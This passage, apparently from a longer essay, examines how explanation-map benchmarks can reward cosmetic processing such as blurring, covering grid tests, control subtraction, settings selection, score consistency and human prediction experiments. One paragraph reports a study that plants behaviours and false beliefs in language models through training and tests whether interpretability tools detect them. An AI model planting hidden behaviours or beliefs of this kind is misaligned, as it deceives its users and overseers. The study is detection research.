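where the average runs over many photographs. Suppose that any two transformations in $\mathcal T$, applied one after the other, amount to a single transformation that is also in $\mathcal T$. Gaussian blurs work like this: a blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 pixels equals a single blur of 5. A researcher who blurs her map before submitting it then can't raise $s^*$, because the tester's search already covers that blur.

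A map with no information about the network can still have a high $s^*$, because some transformations can produce a high-scoring map from the photograph alone. To correct for this, the tester can run the same search on a blank map and subtract its score from $s^*$. If $\mathcal T$ includes an edge filter, an edge map then scores no better than zero. It is impossible to search every transformation, so in practice a benchmark covers a limited family, such as a range of blurs with and without absolute values.

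Tests with human readers are an exception to the definition. If people predict a network's behavior better from a blurred map than from the raw one, the blur has helped them, and the benchmark should count the gain.

### Tests with part of the answer known

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, start from an existing test, the grid pointing game. The tester joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and computes an explanation map for one of the classes. The score is the share of the map's positive importance that falls in that class's cell. Rao and colleagues use only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99 per cent confidence.

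This design partly resists cosmetic gains because a map made without the network, such as an edge map, is the same whichever of the four classes the tester asks about. Its four shares add up to 1, so its average score over the four classes is exactly 0.25, and no blur or rescaling can change that.

Another weakness of the grid is that the network processes all four photographs together, so it may use one to recognize another. If two cells show different breeds of dog, a map for one breed that also highlights the other dog may be correct.

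DiFull, the version that Rao and colleagues propose, removes this doubt by disconnecting the cells. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. Nothing outside a cell can influence that cell's output, so any importance assigned outside it is certainly wrong. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that highlight everything typical of the class, whether or not the network used it. Grad-CAM fails this test because it averages gradients over the whole grid and so highlights both corners.

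Gradient-based methods score almost perfectly on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero by definition. Even Guided Backpropagation passes, so a high score is weak evidence that a gradient-based method explains the model well. DiFull also can't show whether the highlights inside the correct cell are in the right place, and it requires changing the network.

Rao and colleagues used both tests to examine the effect of blurring finished maps with a Gaussian filter. On the ordinary grid, raw maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored poorly, with positive importance almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. On VGG11, a network without batch normalization, blurring improved both methods' scores significantly, and wider blurs helped more. On grids 448 pixels wide, with a blur whose standard deviation was about 64 pixels, Integrated Gradients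 scored higher than Grad-CAM. It also tended to succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM, and the rank correlation between the two methods' scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80.

A blur can help this much because it averages out noise. Suppose the signed importance of a pixel averages 0.1 in the right cell and −0.1 in the other three, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Nearly half the pixels in the wrong cells are then positive by chance, and the right cell's share of positive importance is only 0.30. A blur that cuts the noise to 0.05 raises that share to 0.99, ignoring some leakage at the cell borders. Blurring a map of pure noise leaves the share at 0.25 on average.

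But the gain depended on the network. On ResNet18, blurring still helped Integrated Gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, a step that recentres the values inside a network around zero. Recentring makes the sign of each contribution nearly random and moves the evidence for or against a class into constants that gradient times input leaves out. They repeated the test on a VGG11 with batch normalization and again found no systematic improvement.

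This comparison works much like a control map. The blur, the grids and the explanation method were the same, so if smoothness alone raised scores, they should have risen on both versions of VGG11. On DiFull, blurring even lowered the scores slightly, because it spread importance across the borders. The evidence that the blur removed noise is therefore good, but only for particular pairs of method and network. It also concerns which quarter of a grid matters, so it doesn't show that such a wide blur would help a reader find the important part of a single photograph.

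Grid tests still reward one kind of cosmetic processing. Suppose a map puts 40 per cent of its positive importance in the right cell and 20 per cent in each of the others. A program that keeps only the strongest cell raises the score from 0.40 to 1 without adding any information. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) acknowledge an extreme case in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, where a map that highlights a single pixel could get a perfect score on their own grid test and be no help to anyone.

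Fresz and colleagues also score negative importance, which exposes some maps that are almost entirely positive. Their precision score is the share of positive importance that falls on the right photographs, and their specificity score is the share of importance on the wrong photographs that is negative. B-cos, a type of network that produces its own explanation maps, had high precision but a specificity close to 0 because its maps contain hardly any negative values. Taking absolute values would also reduce any method's specificity to 0.

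Known-answer tests for language models use models with a planted behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They tried to detect the behaviours with four techniques that read or alter a model's internal activations.

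Detection success varied greatly with the training method. Detection was often harder when the planted examples were part of the model's original training data than when a separate round of training added them at the end. It was usually much harder still in models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers. Most earlier benchmarks rely on a separate final round, so their scores may be high partly because behaviours planted that way are often easier to detect. Szablewski and colleagues did not test cosmetic processing, but their results show that a test can be much easier than the real task even when the tester knows the right answer.

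### The best processing for every competitor

Researchers who predict people's gaze can remove hand-tuned processing from the comparison. Bylinskii and colleagues had provided photographs on which everyone could tune the blur of their maps. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017) replaces this tuning with a calculation. A competitor submits the probability $p_i$ that a viewer will look at each pixel $i$, instead of a finished map. For each score, the benchmark then derives the map that would do best on average if those probabilities were correct.

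The expected information gain of a map $q$ that sums to 1 is $\sum_i p_i\log q_i$ plus a constant, where $p_i$ is the probability that the viewer looks at pixel $i$. It is highest when $q=p$. For two pixels with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the correct map averages −0.72 bits, leaving out the constant. A more extreme map with 0.95 and 0.05 averages −0.92 bits because its score is very low whenever the viewer looks at the less likely pixel.

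The best map for correlation is different because the tester compares the submitted map with blurred gaze points. On average, that reference equals the probability map after the same blur, so submitting the blurred probability map is very nearly the best choice. The table gives the best map for six scores. NSS is the map's average value at the points where people looked, after the map is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

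| Score | Best map for predicted probabilities $p$ |
|---|---|
| Information gain, NSS | $p$ itself |
| AUC | $p$, or any map with the same ranking |
| Shuffled AUC | $p$ divided by the general tendency to look at the centre |
| Correlation | $p$ with the same blur as the reference |
| SIM | Found by numerical search; depends on the number of gaze points |

In the earlier five-pixel example, blurring only the misplaced spike raised its SIM score to match the correct spike's. When both are blurred, the correct spike scores 1.00 and the misplaced one 0.50.

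Kümmerer and colleagues tested six gaze predictors on 1,003 photographs, each viewed by 15 people. Rankings differed widely between seven scores with the predictors' original maps, but all seven gave the same ranking with the derived maps. A map's appearance also depended more on the choice of score than on the choice of predictor, so comparing published maps by eye can be very misleading.

Hand-tuned blur can help only if the predicted probabilities are wrong. AIM, an older predictor, got a better NSS with the blurred map that suits the correlation metric than with its own probabilities, because blurring made the probabilities more accurate. That gain is real, since the goal is to predict where people look. The effect disappeared for the better predictors.

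The method doesn't carry over directly to explanation maps, because gaze researchers can observe where people look but nobody can observe a pixel's true importance. An explanation could instead predict something measurable, such as how far the network's confidence will fall when the tester hides a given patch. The tester could then use those predictions to derive the best map for each removal score. Most current methods produce a single number per pixel rather than these predictions, so they would first need a conversion step, fitted in the same way for every method.

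A simpler substitute is the search over $\mathcal T$, in which the tester tunes a blur for every method and every control map on one set of photographs, then scores the blurred maps on another. This keeps a competitor from gaining an advantage by tuning more carefully. But the best blur for deletion may differ from the best blur for insertion, and a user sees only one map. A benchmark that processes the map separately for each score may therefore evaluate an explanation that no user sees.

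### Subtracting the score of a control

Subtraction requires less theory. A benchmark can report every score minus that of an equally processed control map. Suppose a blur has the following effect on a score that runs from 0 to 1:

| Map | Raw | Blurred | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map of the trained network | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gradient map of a randomized network | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
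| Difference | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Nine tenths of the improvement in the top row of the results table also occurs in the bottom row, without a trained network. A table with only the top row would hide this. Whether the remaining 0.02 is real depends on how much the results vary. If the difference in gain between the two maps has a standard deviation of 0.15 across photographs, the tester needs about 225 photographs for 0.02 to equal two standard errors.

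The result also depends on how the differences are scaled. The raw control leaves 0.75 of the scale to gain, while the blurred control leaves only 0.57. Some measures of agreement divide the difference by this remaining room, which here gives 0.20 for the raw map and 0.30 for the blurred one. By that calculation, the blur helped considerably. Neither calculation is wrong, so benchmark designers have to choose one before anyone sees the results.

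Subtracting the score for random words can also reverse an apparent gain. When Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around a text classifier, LIME's combined removal score on film reviews more than doubled, but its margin over random words fell from 0.42 to 0.05.

The result depends on a strong control. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) subtracted the average score of 100 random pixel orders from the removal scores of four explanation methods and a Sobel edge map. The edge map still scored among the best when the least important pixels were removed first. It gives low importance to large areas of even colour, and replacing those with the average colour does little harm to a picture. Random orders don't favour these areas, so subtracting their average score didn't remove the edge map's advantage.

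A benchmark can reduce this problem by subtracting the score of the best of several controls, such as an edge map, a bump in the centre and a map from a randomized network. Frozen baselines could serve as controls for sparse autoencoders. However, a strong control can make a good explanation look weak. If the network relies on edges in the centre of the picture, a correct map will barely beat the controls.

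### Choosing the settings after the results

A researcher can also improve a score by changing how she computes it, without changing the map. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, studied this with the deletion score. They used three options for the number of pixels removed at each step, three for what replaces them (two kinds of noise or a blur), and two for whether to normalize the map. This gave 18 combinations, all based on common practice.

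They then searched these settings for the ones that most favoured a chosen method over its competitors. The table shows the results for a small network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Lower scores are better, and only scores within a row are comparable.

| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
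| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Searching for settings that favor each method can change which one ranks first. On handwritten digits, replacing noise with a blur was enough to move LRP from last place to first. On ordinary photographs and pictures of clothing, however, the gradient stayed ahead under all the settings the search selected.

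Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched for the settings that gave a single method its best score, regardless of how the other methods scored. On digits, LRP's score improved from 25.20 to 7.86 (lower is better). Part of this improvement probably comes from how the score is calculated. The scores appear to be areas that were not divided by the number of steps, so removing twice as many pixels at each step would roughly halve them.

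Such searches can succeed by chance alone. If three methods are equally good and each combination of settings picks a winner at random, a particular method has an 87 per cent chance of winning at least once in five combinations, and a chance above 99.9 per cent in 18. Real settings are related, so the true figures are lower. But if a researcher reports only one combination, readers cannot tell how many she tried.

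The proposed defence, Mean Resilience Rank, ranks the methods under every combination of settings and averages the ranks. Across the four image datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where lower is better. Under the default settings, the gradient had ranked first on three of the four. The standard deviations were 0.14 for LRP and about 0.3 for the other two, so even the averaged ranking is uncertain.

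Averaging makes it pointless to pick one favourable combination, but it takes 18 times the computation. Somebody still has to decide beforehand which settings are reasonable, and including several similar settings gives them more weight in the average. A method's average rank can also change when another method is added to or removed from the comparison.

Fixing the settings before anyone submits takes less work and prevents competitors from picking favorable settings afterwards. But competitors can then tune their maps to the fixed settings, much as video engineers sharpen films to raise their VMAF scores. Fixed settings therefore work best with a control that receives the same tuning.

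### Checking whether a score is consistent

If a score measures the quality of explanation methods, it should rank them in roughly the same order on different photographs. Tomsett and colleagues tested this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing. They treat each photograph as a judge who ranks the methods:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between the judges, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every photograph and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

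On 10,000 small photographs, the highest alpha of any removal score was 0.48. Different scores for the same maps also agreed poorly. Scores from removing the most important pixels first and from removing the least important first correlated at 0.11 to 0.77, depending on the explanation method. Even with the same order of removal, scores from replacing pixels with the average colour and with random colours correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

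An average over many photographs can still be meaningful when alpha is low. If one method beats another on 55 per cent of 10,000 photographs, its overall lead is ten standard errors from a tie. But a user who wants to understand one decision has only one photograph, and for a single photograph the score is barely better than a coin toss for choosing which map to trust.

A good score must rank methods consistently, but a high alpha doesn't make a score resistant to cosmetic gains, because a biased score can be consistent too. A score that measured only smoothness might rank the methods in the same order on every photograph and reach an alpha of 1. Similarly, including the edge map in Tomsett and colleagues' comparison raised the highest alpha from 0.37 to 0.48, because the edge map usually came near the bottom.

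Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise alpha by changing how the network was trained. They added masked and blurred pictures to the normal training pictures, so that the pictures in a removal test would resemble ones the network had been trained on. They also replaced the usual training penalty, $-\log p$, with focal loss, $-(1-p)^\gamma\log p$, where $p$ is the network's confidence in the correct class. Focal loss shrinks the penalty on pictures that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence, which discourages overconfidence.

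The two changes together raised alpha by an average of 0.07 across 12 explanation methods, five image datasets and eight scores, but the effect varied widely. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one score and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. On photographs of birds, RISE ranked first of four methods by deletion score for more than 80 per cent of the pictures, up from about 60 per cent.

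The new training lowered accuracy on ordinary bird photographs from 76.6 to 73.9 per cent and took more computing time. More fundamentally, the benchmark then evaluates explanations of a specially trained network. This may be acceptable for comparing explanation methods in general, but it can't show whether a map is right about a network that a hospital already uses. Gomez and Mouchère also made the training masks from a coarse 7 by 7 grid, which might suit methods with similarly coarse maps. A blurred control could test this.

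Grid tests can be more consistent than removal scores. With a ResNet-50, Fresz and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.71 for precision on grids drawn from 1,000 classes and 0.88 on grids of cats and sports cars. But alpha stayed below 0.6 with VGG11, so a benchmark that is reliable for one network may not be reliable for another.

### Letting people predict the model

The most direct way to test whether readers learn from an explanation map is to ask them to predict what the network will do next. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such an experiment with 1,150 people. Participants saw five pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, explanation maps. They then predicted the network's answers on seven new pictures without maps, and repeated this twice more. No one saw more than one kind of map.

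Several details of this design block cosmetic gains. People don't see the maps during the test, so a map that merely encodes the answer doesn't help them. In two of the three tasks, the network was wrong on half the pictures, so people couldn't succeed by naming the animal themselves. One group saw control maps that highlight eye-catching parts of a picture without using the network, in case any map at all makes people pay more attention.

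The table shows each group's accuracy relative to people who saw no maps, combined over the three rounds. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves of two plant families | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
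| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion (which hides one patch at a time) and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant improvement for wolves and huskies, where the network relied on the background. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so for leaves. No map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. Knowing that the ears matter is little use if the reader can't tell which feature of the ears the network responds to.

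They also compared these results with deletion scores and found no sign that better scores were associated with more useful maps. The results give weak evidence of a slightly negative relation, since they cover only six methods and two tasks where maps helped at all. They don't support using deletion scores as a substitute for testing maps with readers.

Ratings can't replace a test of whether people can predict a model's decisions. Bhusal and colleagues asked students to rate maps for sufficiency and trust, but did not check whether students who felt they understood one decision could predict the next. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly ask that claims about a model's inner workings predict its failures before they occur.

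The design used by Colin and colleagues would suit a test of post-processing well, although they didn't run one. One group would learn from raw maps, another from blurred maps, and two more from raw and blurred controls. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent, each group would need about 1,100 answers, or roughly 160 people giving seven answers each. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per group, enough only to detect larger effects. They paid each person $1.40, so the larger groups would cost about $220 each. But their participants were members of the public, and a map that helps them may not be the best one for a radiologist.

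### Optimizing within the rules

Some of these designs treat competitors' tuning of their maps as a problem. Hsia and colleagues, however, argue that tuning for a good benchmark should bring real progress. They don't demand a perfect measure, but they hope that measures of explanation will improve as definitions of privacy did. Differential privacy, now a rigorous standard for protecting personal data, emerged only after critics had found faults in many earlier definitions.

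The objection is right about where the fault lies. A rule against blurring would be hard to enforce and would also exclude blurs that help readers. Publishing each result with the score of an equally processed control would show when a gain is cosmetic, without banning any method. But the comparison with image classification, cited as a benchmark that worked, is limited because an explanation map usually has no correct version to check it against, whereas a photograph of a husky has a correct label that no competitor can influence.

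Prediction tests come closest to having such a label, because the network's answers to new pictures are known. Someone who optimizes her maps for this test has to teach people how the network behaves, which is the progress that Hsia and colleagues ask for. But if she knows the test pictures in advance, she can instead hide the network's answers to them in the maps that participants study beforehand, so the tester should choose those pictures only after receiving her method.
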